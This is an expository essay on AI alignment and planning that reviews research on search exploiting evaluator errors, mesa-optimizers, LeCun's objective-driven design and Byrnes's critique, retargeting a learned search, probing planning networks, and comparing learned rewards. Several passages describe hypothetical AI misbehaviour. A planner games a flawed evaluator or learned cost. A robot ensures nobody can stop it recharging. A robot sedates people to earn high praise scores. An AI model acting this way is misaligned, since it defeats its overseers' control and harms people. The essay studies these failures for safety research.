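Suppose engineers want a machine that makes diamonds. They build an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and an agent that looks for the plan with the highest estimate. Turner points out that the agent then aims for a high estimate rather than for diamonds. Some plans get a high estimate because of a mistake in the evaluator, and a powerful search over a large enough set of plans will find them. Training the agent to follow the evaluator more faithfully makes this worse. A simpler goal doesn't solve the problem, because its evaluator also makes mistakes.

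Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work. At first they behave alike. As the child who cares about ratings learns more about his mother, he finds ways to earn a high rating without working. The child who cares about work may also make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for plans that fool him.

Turner therefore prefers agents that value the outcome directly and consider a limited range of plans. He accepts that the danger is small when an agent compares a few ordinary plans or has only a few actions available. So his argument applies only weakly to a cart controlled by two positive weights, and much more strongly to a neural network that scores long, varied plans.

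Other alignment researchers reply that an evaluator can make mistakes as long as they are too hard for that particular search to find, and that engineers can help by giving the evaluator the reasoning behind each plan as well as the plan. They add that valuing the outcome directly doesn't avoid the difficulty. If trainers mistakenly reward a machine for holding a picture of diamonds in front of a camera, it may come to value pictures and pursue them as effectively as it would have pursued diamonds.

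Turner answers that values can be somewhat wrong without disaster because the agent isn't searching for their flaws, whereas one badly overrated plan is enough to mislead an exhaustive search. Both sides rely mainly on thought experiments. The results for Wall support Turner's account of the mechanism and show that repeated sampling is enough to produce it, even without great intelligence. The six combinations with few losses support the reply that an evaluator can be good enough for a given search.

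### How well the remedies work

Limiting the search is the easiest remedy. Marklund and colleagues prove that however little information the designers can convey, there is some reward and some degree of optimisation with which an agent does better than one with no information. The proof requires that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. But designers can't work out from the theorem how much optimisation is right. Tian and colleagues had to carry out the plans to learn that 11 iterations was best on Wall. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, a softer version of best-of-N, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, reduced the harm from a weak reward model.

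Penalties for leaving the training data have stronger support, but the type of penalty matters. When Tian and colleagues limited actions to the range in the training data, success rose from 39% to 52% on Wall but fell from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on another navigation task. Some failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

A different penalty worked much better. The model predicts one state for every five actions, and a small extra network estimates the sum of those actions from the predicted states before and after them. The planner adds a penalty if the sum of the plan's actions differs from this estimate. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%. With another model and planner, it raised success from 56% to 94%. It added at most 3.1% to planning time.

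The penalty can work without identifying every failing plan, because it only has to make a bad plan look worse than the alternatives. In the earlier example, adding 50 to the predicted cost of each badly misjudged plan would raise it to 100. That is still only half the plan's true cost of 200, but a planner that compares 1,000 plans would now pick an ordinary plan with a predicted cost of about 84.

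Huang and colleagues penalize answers that are too far from those the language model normally gives. They prove that this method achieves the best regret possible in their setting, up to minor factors, and that its performance doesn't deteriorate as N grows. Their experimental results are consistent with this. *From Curiosity to Caution* also proves that the right penalty improves on best-of-N in a simplified setting with bell-curve rewards. But such penalties also count against good plans that are unusual.

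Engineers can also represent uncertainty about the cost by training an ensemble of several versions. In the two-room grid, McKinney and colleagues averaged five learned rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as its sampler. The experiment is small, and they caution that ensembles may not solve the problem at a larger scale. Averaging helps most when the versions' errors differ. In the bell-curve example, averaging five independent errors would cut the gap between predicted and true cost at 1,000 plans from 10.4 to 3.0. If all five had the same error, the gap would stay at 10.4.

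Improving the evaluator removes the errors themselves. On Wall, the failing plans exploited position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. Planning with a model fine-tuned on corrected labels solved 82% of the problems, compared with 76% for the original model with the penalty. When engineers don't know where the errors are, they can use the planner to find them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* proposes running the planner, correcting its trajectories, and retraining the model on them. Each round covers only the plans that the current search finds, so a stronger search may need more rounds.

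## Whether explicit search exposes or hides a wrong objective

Engineers could repair the planner in the Wall task because they had traced its error to bad labels in the model's training data. A hand-written planner makes such repairs easier because it keeps its model and its cost in separate, labelled places. Explicit planning is appealing in AI safety partly because people know where to look for a wrong objective if training produces one.

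In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worried about neural networks that learn to search without being programmed to, which they call mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer compares possible plans by an objective that emerged during training, and its programmers may not know that it is searching. They suggest that programmers might make this less likely by writing the search themselves and leaving only the objective to training, because a network attached to a strong planner would gain less from learning to plan on its own.

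The paper also appeared as a series of forum posts, where a reader asked how this helps if the danger comes from a wrong objective, since training still supplies the objective. One reply was that the suggestion is only meant to prevent a hidden search, not to make the objective right. Another was that programmers gain access to the objective. They can train it directly towards a chosen goal or restrict its form, whereas in a large network that had learned its own search, they wouldn't know which weights held the objective. The same respondent conceded that the objective could still be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations.

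The argument from access has four premises:

- Location: the objective sits in a known place.
- Legibility: people can read what sits there.
- Exclusivity: no other part of the system carries objectives of its own.
- Control: changing the objective redirects the system.

### LeCun's proposal and the known place

Yann LeCun wants to base general AI on explicit planning. The design in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) uses a learned world model to predict the results of actions. A task objective measures how far each predicted outcome is from the goal, and fixed guardrail objectives add a cost for unsafe states anywhere along the plan. The system then searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. In his slides, LeCun describes this as identical to model predictive control (MPC) and says such systems would be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

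LeCun's earlier position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides the cost into two parts. Programmers write the intrinsic cost, which measures the agent's discomfort at each moment, and training never changes it. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost, much like a learned terminal cost. In the lecture, he recommends replacing reinforcement learning with MPC and using reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction.

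In a January 2026 New York Times interview, summarised by NYU (2026), LeCun again warned that the industry's focus on large language models leads to a dead end, and called for systems that understand the physical world better. His own company, AMI Labs, is now trying to build AI that chooses actions by planning with a world model.

The location premise holds for a simple version of this design. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI and one of the design's main critics, argues that it is useful to know which block of numbers is the world model and which is the critic, even if nobody can interpret either. Programmers know what each block does and how training updates it, and this changes what they can try when something goes wrong.

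The premise is weaker when the system plans at several levels. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris, and its plan begins with getting to an airport. The level below therefore minimises the distance to the airport, and its plan begins with going down to the street to find a taxi. A person set only the top-level cost. The system's own plans set the lower-level costs that determine its movements, so programmers know where each of these costs is stored but not what it will be. LeCun's design adds guardrails at every level, so it is important that they are right.

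### Whether people can write or read the cost

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable AI controllable or kind. LeCun's paper suggests terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. The hunger term could be a line of code that checks the battery, and anyone could read it. But people might one day decide not to recharge the machine, so a sufficiently capable planner could lower its expected hunger by making sure nobody can stop it from recharging. The same reasoning applies to the pain and curiosity terms.

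In this example, someone could read the cost correctly and still not see what is wrong with it. The harmful plan follows from the cost, the world model and the available actions together, so a reader would have to do some of the planning to foresee it. That is easy for a small robot with a charging dock, but it may be impossible for a machine that can persuade people or invent technology.

LeCun's paper also mentions social terms, such as ones that make human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. It gives no method for computing them, so Byrnes works through one guess. In it, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether nearby people are joyful and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the programmers then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

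A robot could score very well by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it for more, because those people would praise it, seem joyful and feel no pain. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is pretty likely and sees no strong reason to expect otherwise, though he doesn't claim that a robot would necessarily do this specific thing.

He also points out that the frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the robot has tried. As the last section described, a planner searches for errors in both. For example, the robot might find that adding certain textures to a film of happy people makes the network give it an extremely high score. Freezing the network stops its scores from drifting but also preserves its mistakes.

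One reader objected that in LeCun's design the cost would take the world model's internal variables as input instead of video. Byrnes replied that this might make the scores more reliable in new scenes but could make labelling much harder, since people would have to rate states of a representation they don't understand. He also pointed out that those variables change as the world model learns, while the cost is supposed to stay fixed.

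Training can change what a fixed formula penalizes by changing the formula's inputs. Suppose a guardrail adds a large penalty whenever a variable z in the model exceeds 12, and z is at first the cart's distance from the mark in metres. Further training then rescales the model's variables so that z is half that distance. The model's predictions are as good as before, but under the same guardrail the cart can now go 24 metres from the mark without a penalty.

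LeCun came closest to replying to Byrnes's post in a lecture he gave about ten months later. He argues there that the planner minimises the guardrail costs whenever it acts, so safety doesn't depend on what training happened to reward. This is a good reason to expect the machine to follow its cost, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's question of whether anyone can write a cost that would be safe to follow.

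The two positions are closer for less capable machines. Engineers can write and check a limit on a robot's speed or grip, as they do in ordinary MPC, without having to define kindness. The disagreement is about systems with far more options, where a short list of physical limits leaves most harmful plans available. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because people are sometimes kind, but he wants researchers to find it before they make these systems more capable.

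When the cost is learned, its form determines how much of it people can read. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent would behave the same way in these mazes whether its objective was to reach doors or to reach red things. If the agent is a single network, the obvious check is to put it in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. If it has a separate cost function, engineers can compare the scores that function gives to a scene with the agent at a blue door and a scene with the agent beside a red chair, without letting the agent act. If the cost has named terms, they may also see a large weight on colour.

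This is an advantage of having the cost in a known place, but somebody has to think to test colour. A network that scores camera images could depend on thousands of features, and nobody would think to test them all. Even a cost with a few named terms can mislead a reader if its weights make up for a wrong model or a short horizon, as earlier sections showed.

### Objectives in other parts of the system

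A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that the labels on the parts are misleading. The actor, which proposes actions, and the critic could each develop a world model and some ability to plan, and information about values could end up in the world model. On this view, people should ignore the labels and look at how training shapes each part. Byrnes replied that the main danger is a system whose parts all do their labelled jobs and still produce a harmful plan. He considers a hidden planner inside the world model unlikely and thinks programmers could guard against it.

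The commenter agreed that some of these cases are improbable, but named two ordinary failures that don't require concealment. The critic may estimate future cost poorly, and the actor may learn to maximise something other than the critic's score. Evidence from existing planners supports this milder worry. The network that sets a planner's cost can compute the action itself and encode it in the cost, and a model trained together with the cost can contain part of what looks like a preference.

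The component that proposes plans can matter as much as the cost. Suppose the cart is at 10, and a one-step planner scores pushes with the designers' cost, x₁² + u². The best push is −5. But to save time, the planner scores only the pushes proposed by a trained network, which are +1, +2 and +3. Their costs are 122, 148 and 178, so the planner picks +1 and moves the cart away from the mark. The cost is what the designers wanted, and the planner correctly chose the lowest-cost push it was given.

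Large planning problems make such shortcuts necessary. Hubinger and colleagues note that the best programs for Go, chess and shogi combined a hand-written tree search with learned heuristics. MuZero, for example, uses a network's predictions of likely moves to decide which branches to explore. In these games a long search can eventually correct a bad suggestion by returning to moves it skipped, but a planner that only scores a handful of suggestions can't go back to the options left out.

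Hubinger and colleagues suggested that hand-written search might at least weaken the incentive for a network to learn its own. They have a simple model of that incentive, which measures optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend across N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Learning a search that contributes x bits in every situation uses up f(x) of them, so each situation receives

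(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000, N is 100, and a 20-bit search uses up 500 bits of training. Without the learned search, each situation gets 10 bits. With it, each gets 5 bits from the remaining training and 20 from the search, for a total of 25.

Their model doesn't include a hand-written planner, but if we add one that contributes 20 bits in every situation, the totals become 30 without the learned search and 45 with it, so the learned search still adds 15. Hand-written search reduces the incentive to learn search only if it finds the same improvements the learned search would, for instance because the planner already finds nearly the best plan. A weak planner leaves much more to improve. The racing drone's planner looks only two steps ahead, so its cost network has to do any longer planning the race requires, whether by learned rules of thumb or by something more like search.

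### Retargeting a search

Some researchers hope to control systems that learned to search without a hand-written planner. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, assumes that a capable AI will contain a general search process that can work towards many different goals, and that one of its internal concepts will be close to what people want it to aim for, such as the user's intention. Researchers would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to target that concept.

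Wentworth says that rewiring a system to pursue a chosen target would completely remove the inner alignment problem, because people would set the system's objective directly. They would still have to choose the right target. He would not trust the method with a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that people would need to repeat the rewiring during training.

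An explicit planner seems ideal for this proposal, because nobody has to find the search. One commenter noted that the proposal works as well when programmers wrote the search themselves. The programmers would look for concepts in the world model and set the value of each by hand. The commenter listed several unsolved difficulties, including what value to give each concept and what happens when a new plan or invention falls outside a concept's familiar cases. The system would also need to be safe before it had learned the concepts.

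Even in a very simple planner, editing the goal may not be enough. Suppose the designers now want the cart to stop 10 to the right of the mark. They change the stage cost from x² + u² to (x − 10)² + u², but leave the trained terminal cost at 1.618x², which estimates future cost under the old goal. The cart then comes to rest at about 6.2 with a two-step horizon and about 8.5 with a three-step horizon, because the planner minimizes the sum of the new stage cost and the old terminal cost. The designers need to change the terminal cost to 1.618(x − 10)² as well.

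That is easy for the cart, because the new terminal cost has the same shape as the old one. In harder problems, the estimate that guides the search may work for only one goal. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose position evaluation and tables of solved endgames are designed to help it win. They would be of little use if the goal were to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, and it would need new ones.

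Wentworth replied that a general search can create its own heuristics by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps with any start and end points. His critics expect specialised heuristics to be so much faster that training will favour them. One defender of the proposal answered that a retargeted system might be less efficient but still good enough.

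Another objection is that the important decisions may happen outside the search process. A system might use search as a subroutine, while some other part chooses useful subgoals, turns each into a search problem with suitable heuristics, and passes it to the subroutine. Holding the subroutine to one target would then break the system, and the hard part would be aligning whatever formulates the problems. Wentworth answered that researchers should retarget only the outermost search, which could still set its own subproblems. In LeCun's example, they would change "Paris" at the top level, and the trips to the airport and the street would change accordingly.

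Wentworth's critic accepted that a trained system could be built this way, but expected real systems to rely more on habits suited to their training tasks and less on search. Wentworth expects specifying the problem to be most of the alignment work. Explicit planning therefore helps most when the designers have also written the outermost objective. The racing drone has no outermost objective that its designers could edit. Its cost weights change at every step and none of them specifies a destination, so the simplest way to send the drone somewhere else would be to feed its network the position of a different gate.

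### Networks that plan without a cost slot

Research on networks that learned to plan by themselves shows what engineers have to do when there is no labelled cost. The clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers studied DRC, a type of recurrent network that keeps a memory from one move to the next. It was trained with reinforcement learning to solve the puzzles, without being given a world model, a planner or a cost function.

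Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, the probes predicted which direction the agent would next arrive from and which way it would next push a box off the square. These predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to revise routes that didn't work.

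To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added activity that meant "never" to squares on the short route, and activity for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of the agent levels and 56% to 81% of the box levels, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of the same size succeeded in at most 34%. The boxes still ended on the targets, so the edits had changed the agent's plan but not its goal.

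In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found the plan in a more direct form in another network of this type. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing these channels' memory cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Editing the channels for box movement made the agent take a chosen alternative move 86.3% of the time.

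The same group's earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), relied on probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these probes also pick up channels that only correlate with the plan. For the agent's own movements, editing through a probe worked 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for editing channels directly. A probe can therefore predict a plan well without showing exactly where the network stores it.

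Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimizer and compare its learned values with its training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. They found no sign of this penalty in the channels, which don't measure the length of a plan. The network still tends to choose short routes because it extends routes a few squares at a time from both ends, so a short one usually connects first and then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

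Someone looking in the channels for a cost per step would wrongly conclude that plan length doesn't affect the network's choices. A hand-written search that stops at the first plan to reach the target will also tend to favour short plans, even if its cost ignores length. Programmers can look up the stopping rule in a hand-written search, but Taufeeque and colleagues had to work out the network's rule from its weights.

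It is less clear that they found an objective as Hubinger and colleagues define it, which is an explicitly represented function that a search uses to score its options. The channels record which moves the network favours, and obstacles and targets both change the channels' values, so planning and evaluation are mixed, which a separate cost function is meant to avoid.

Language models raise similar difficulties. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model that moved through a grid towards a goal. Probes of its internal activity recovered a rough map, the goal's approximate position and multi-step plans. When the model reasoned before acting, that activity shifted from spatial information towards the next action. Someone looking for the goal would therefore need to choose the right moment to probe as well as the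 right part of the model.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, asked a coding model to write programs with two to four subtasks. They found activity that represented the next subtask in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the current position. They could describe the coming operation from these outputs over 90% of the time while the model was still indenting the line. When they copied the outputs from a Python program into a C++ one, the model began the same operation in C++ about 87% of the time.

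These 122 heads were enough to carry the subtask, but other heads could carry it too. When the researchers stopped almost all the other heads in the upper layers from attending to the relevant text, the model still completed most subtasks. It also did nearly as well as before when they blocked the 122 heads instead, so an engineer who erased the goal from the place where it was easiest to read would have changed very little. Performance fell sharply only after they blocked 250 heads.

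Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly refers back to the task in the prompt and compares it with the code written so far to determine what remains, instead of storing its goal for long. By changing the information that attention heads took from the task description, they could switch the model to a different subtask halfway through. The closest thing this model has to a labelled place for its goal is the text of the request, which anyone can read and edit, but people can't read or edit objectives that training put in the weights this way.

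A value that can be read from a model may also fail to control its behaviour. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight language models on a small maze and a simulated online shop. They trained probes to predict which action would lead to a better result. In the maze, the probe was right and the model's choice was wrong in 34% to 58% of the situations tested, while the reverse happened in less than 2%. In the shop, the corresponding figures were about 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%.

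The researchers trained the probes on the right answers, so the results show only that the information was available inside the models. The models may not have calculated those values in order to choose. Pushing the internal activity in the direction the probe read had small, inconsistent effects on the choice. A different edit, based on how the activity normally changes when one action becomes better than another, worked more reliably. Using the probe to determine when to apply it, this edit raised one model's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

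An explicit planner carries out the lowest-cost plan among those it has scored. Engineers can therefore be sure that the cost they are reading decides between those plans, though they may still misread it or overlook the component that proposed the plans.

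## Ways to test a learned cost and keep it readable

The simplest way to test a learned cost is to plan with it and watch what the machine does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good cost may fail this test because the search for the best plan went wrong, and a bad cost may pass because the test never reaches the outcomes that the cost ranks wrongly. Suppose the designers prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned cost ranks A first, then C, then B. The machine goes to A, so the cost passes. If A later becomes unreachable, the machine goes to C instead of B. Other tests involve examining the cost directly, or changing part of the planner and observing the effect.

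### Comparing two costs directly

Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), measures the distance between two costs without any planning. It first removes shaping. The engineer chooses a spread of states and actions, and converts each cost c(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state, into

C(s, a, s′) = c(s, a, s′) + average of [γc(s′, A, S′) − c(s, A, S′) − γc(S, A, S′)].

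The average runs over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently from the chosen distribution. Shaping changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so it cancels. The engineer then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted costs over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent costs, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Correlation does not depend on the costs' scale or on added constants. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes EPIC as unaffected by scale, shift and shaping.

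In the simple cart example, the position x, the push u and the next position x′ are each −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and there is no discounting. The table compares the designers' cost with two shaped versions of it. All three have the same best policy with the original motor.

| Stage cost | Converted cost, without constants | Distance from the designers' cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designers': x² + u² | x′² + u² | 0 |
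| Shaped, next position left as a variable: −2x² + u² + 3x′² | x′² + u² | 0 |
| Shaped, next position replaced by x + u: x² + 6xu + 4u² | x′² + 6xu + 4u² | 0.56 |

The 0.56 is a useful warning because the third cost stops being equivalent when the motor weakens. EPIC detects this because its comparison includes transitions that the original motor can't produce.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of distances that do use the model. One version starts with any fixed policy and calculates V(s), the total future cost of following it from state s. It replaces the cost of each action with the average of c(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states. It then divides each of the two converted costs by its overall size, to remove scale, and measures how far apart the results are.

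This example uses the policy that moves the cart to the mark in one push. With the original motor, V is 2x² for the designers' cost and −x² for the third cost in the table. Both costs convert to x² + 4xu + 3u², so the distance between them is 0. With the motor at half strength, V is 5x² for both, but the designers' cost converts to x² + 5xu + 2.25u² and the third cost to x² + 11xu + 5.25u², so the distance is no longer 0. Engineers therefore need to repeat this comparison for every model the planner might get.

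In return, STARC's guarantee is stronger than EPIC's. For environments with finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC's guarantee covers new environments, but its limit on regret depends on the overall size of the rewards. When all policies score almost alike, even the worst policy can fall within that limit. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

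Neither distance accounts for the effect of a short planning horizon. Both can be 0 between the original cart cost and the version shaped by 5x², even though the shaping made a one-step planner push much harder.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts performance in a maze where a simulated robot must get round a wall. They learned rewards by several methods, measured each one's distance from the true reward, and trained new agents on it. Scores closer to zero are better:

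| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Score, original maze | Score, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
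| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances revealed the problem, but watching the agents trained alongside the two inferred rewards would not have, because they scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat the test. It matches the true reward except near one distant state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random moves seldom reach that state, so the test measured a tiny distance between the two rewards, even though agents trained on Mirage did very badly. A planner that searches hard will look for such states, so the test transitions should include some from the planner's proposed plans.

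Estimating these distances from data brings other problems. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance from samples for a simulated robot arm. On their scale, unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart and opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, though the real distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the four tested rewards correctly, so they are better for ranking costs than for judging one alone.

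Both methods also need a second cost for comparison. Engineers rarely have the designers' objective as a formula, but they may have a hand-written cost. They can measure how far training has moved the learned cost from it, but that distance doesn't establish which cost is better. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing costs learned by different methods, since those that agree are more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods use the same data or the same wrong model.

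### Simplifying a cost before reading it

Shaping can also make a cost easier to read. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) train a potential function so that the shaping it adds makes a learned reward as simple as possible, and then plot the result. They measure simplicity in several ways, including how close the reward is to zero on most transitions and how little it changes from one step to the next. The procedure only needs the reward's outputs, so it works for a neural network as well as for a formula.

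Jenner and Gleave took a 10×10 grid with a reward of 1 on a single square and added shaping that made the plot of the reward hard to read. Their procedure recovered something close to the original reward, even when the shaping was random. But rewards learned from comparisons in the grids stayed very noisy, and rewards inferred from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise is probably real error, since shaping can't remove it. An engineer could tell from this noise that something is wrong with the learned reward, but might not be able to tell what.

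A plot can also look right when the cost will still mislead the planner. The cart's cost x² + 6xu + 4u² contains the original motor's prediction. Shaping it by −3x² gives 4x² + 6xu + 4u² − 3x′², which equals x² + u² on every transition the original motor can produce. A plot of recorded transitions would therefore look exactly like the designers' cost, but the planner would still push by the wrong amount after the motor weakened. To see the difference, the engineer would have to include transitions from motors of other strengths.

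### Planning again and editing

In a replanning test, engineers keep the learned cost and change another part of the planner. They score the resulting behaviour by the designers' objective, and make the same change to a planner with the hand-written cost for comparison. The cart with a weight of 4/3 on distance fails this test because it performs worse once its model is corrected.

Lengthening a planner's horizon can reveal that a learned weight includes the cost of later steps. Suppose the engineers take the one-step planner's trained weight of 1.618 and apply it to every step of a very long plan. The push rises from 0.62 to 0.70 of the distance, and the true cost of a long run from 10 rises from 161.8 to 163.7. With the designers' weight of 1, lengthening the plan cuts the true cost from 166.7 to 161.8. The longer plan does worse with the learned weight because it counts the cost of later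 steps twice.

Engineers can also run a better solver on the same planning problem. If the predicted cost falls but real performance gets worse, the weaker solver may not have exposed errors in the cost or the model, as happened in the early iterations of the Wall task. The weights may also have been compensating for the weaker solver's mistakes. For learned rewards in general, McKinney and colleagues call for more evaluations that train a new agent from scratch, which is a similar test.

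If a learned cost fails a replanning test, it depends on the part the engineers replaced, but passing shows only that it still works after the particular change they tried. For example, the shaped cost for the cart with momentum would pass with a weaker motor but fail if the wheels slipped.

In an editing test, the engineer reads the cost, writes down how behaviour should change if one weight changes, and then changes the weight and runs the planner. The prediction has to come from reading the cost, because anyone can find out what the planner will do by running it.

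Suppose the engineer expects doubling the effort weight to cut the cart's one-step push from half the distance to a third, as it does with the designers' cost. The shaped version has a stage cost of x² + 6xu + 4u² and a terminal cost of −2x². Doubling its effort weight from 4 to 8 cuts the push to a sixth of the distance instead. The test therefore detects the shaping even though the motor and the model haven't changed.

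Editing one term at a time can miss how terms work together. If two terms do the same job, removing either one may change little, even though removing both changes a lot. The test would still be useful for the Lexus, whose engineers credited its speed partly to a larger weight on heading. They could return that weight to its hand-tuned value, keep the other weights fixed and see whether the car slows down.

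Two studies of learned MPC costs ran far more limited tests than these. Tao and colleagues tested their trained quadrotor on new flight paths, in a simulator with sensor noise and realistic air resistance. In *Stability-informed Bayesian Optimization for MPC Cost Function Learning*, Hirt, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to add a term to a hand-written cost. Their planner swings a simulated double pendulum upright. In one experiment, the planner's model had both links 20% too long, one mass at twice its true value and the other at half.

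With the learned term, the pendulum reached the upright position faster and overshot less. Hirt and colleagues also checked that the planner's minimum cost fell at every step, a standard sign of stability. They compared runs with and without the term, which shows that it helps but not what it represents. Since they knew the true lengths and masses, they could have put them into the model and rerun the trained planner. That would have shown how much the term depended on the model's errors.

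Neither study reports testing the learned cost with a corrected model or a different horizon, measuring its distance from another cost, or checking a prediction about an edit. Jin and colleagues did shorten the horizon in their study of inferred costs, but even the best method there was inexact.

### Limiting what training can change

Engineers can also restrict the form of the cost before training starts. A general quadratic cost can put a weight on any product of two variables and a linear term on each variable. For Tao and colleagues' quadrotor, which has 13 state variables and 4 controls, that makes 170 numbers for each planned step. They instead trained a simpler form with only 17 weights, which stay the same at every step. Each weight multiplies the squared difference between one variable and a fixed reference value. Tao and colleagues call this form interpretable and say the general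 form's physical meaning is less clear.

The restriction rules out terms like 6xu, and training can't move the reference. The trained quadrotor still followed all nine test paths more closely than one with hand-tuned weights, including eight not in the training set. On a typical ten-second path, the average error fell from 8.6 to 6.9 centimetres. Tao and colleagues never trained the general form, so they didn't measure how much the restriction reduces performance. A restriction did reduce performance for Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird, which, with a very short horizon, reached the best rate of eating only when its reward was unrestricted.

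Even 17 labelled weights can be misread. Training cut the weights on all four controls from 0.1 to 0.01, the lowest value that Tao and colleagues allowed. The training signal measured only tracking error and did not penalize control effort, so the final 0.01 reflects the limit they set. The result also depended on the starting weights. Training from the hand-tuned weights found little improvement. It did much better after the researchers halved the initial position weights from 10 to 5. Those weights then stayed at about 5, so their final value mostly reflects the researchers' choice of starting point rather than a learned preference.

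A learned cost with a restricted form can still compensate for an error in the model, as the cart's single weight of 4/3 did. Correcting the model removes the reason to change the weight. If engineers see a push move the cart twice as far as predicted, they can double the motor strength in the model and leave the weight at 1.

Hirt and colleagues chose to learn the cost instead of correcting the model. They argue that accurate models aren't always available, and that a more accurate model doesn't always give better control. They also say that a planner with a learned model has to allow for the model's uncertainty, which often makes it too cautious. They didn't compare the two approaches on the pendulum, so their results don't show how well correcting the model would have worked. Amos and colleagues' pendulum experiment gives some support to the claim that accuracy doesn't always improve control,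 since the model that best predicted the pendulum's movements gave worse imitation. Engineers can combine the two approaches by correcting the errors they can measure and training the cost only on what remains.

### Treating a written cost as evidence

All these methods take the hand-written cost as a reliable starting point, but designers make mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the setting they had in mind. It builds on the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, in which the best reward differs from the designers' objective because the agent is limited, but it addresses written rewards that differ from the objective because of the designer's own limitations.

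The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. A reward consists of weights on features, such as the number of grass squares a robot crosses. Let φ be the average feature counts that the written reward produces in training. The probability that the designer's true weights are w is then

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

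P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward, w·φ is how good the resulting behaviour is under w, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards the designer could have written, each with its own φ. Dividing by Z(w) stops the rule from favouring weights that give every possible behaviour a high score.

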